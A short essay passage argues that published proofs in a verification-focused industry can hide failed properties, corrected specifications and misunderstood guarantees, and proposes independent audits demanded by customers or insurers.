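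Published proofs are this industry's most distinctive safeguard, because anyone can check them without trusting the company. But a company can publish its successes and leave out the properties it couldn't prove, the specifications it had to correct, and the customers who misunderstood a guarantee. An independent auditor with access to all its attempts could publish figures on all three. Neither a company's legal form nor its investors can ensure that it writes better specifications, but it would have a commercial reason to do so if a customer or an insurer required such an audit before signing a contract.
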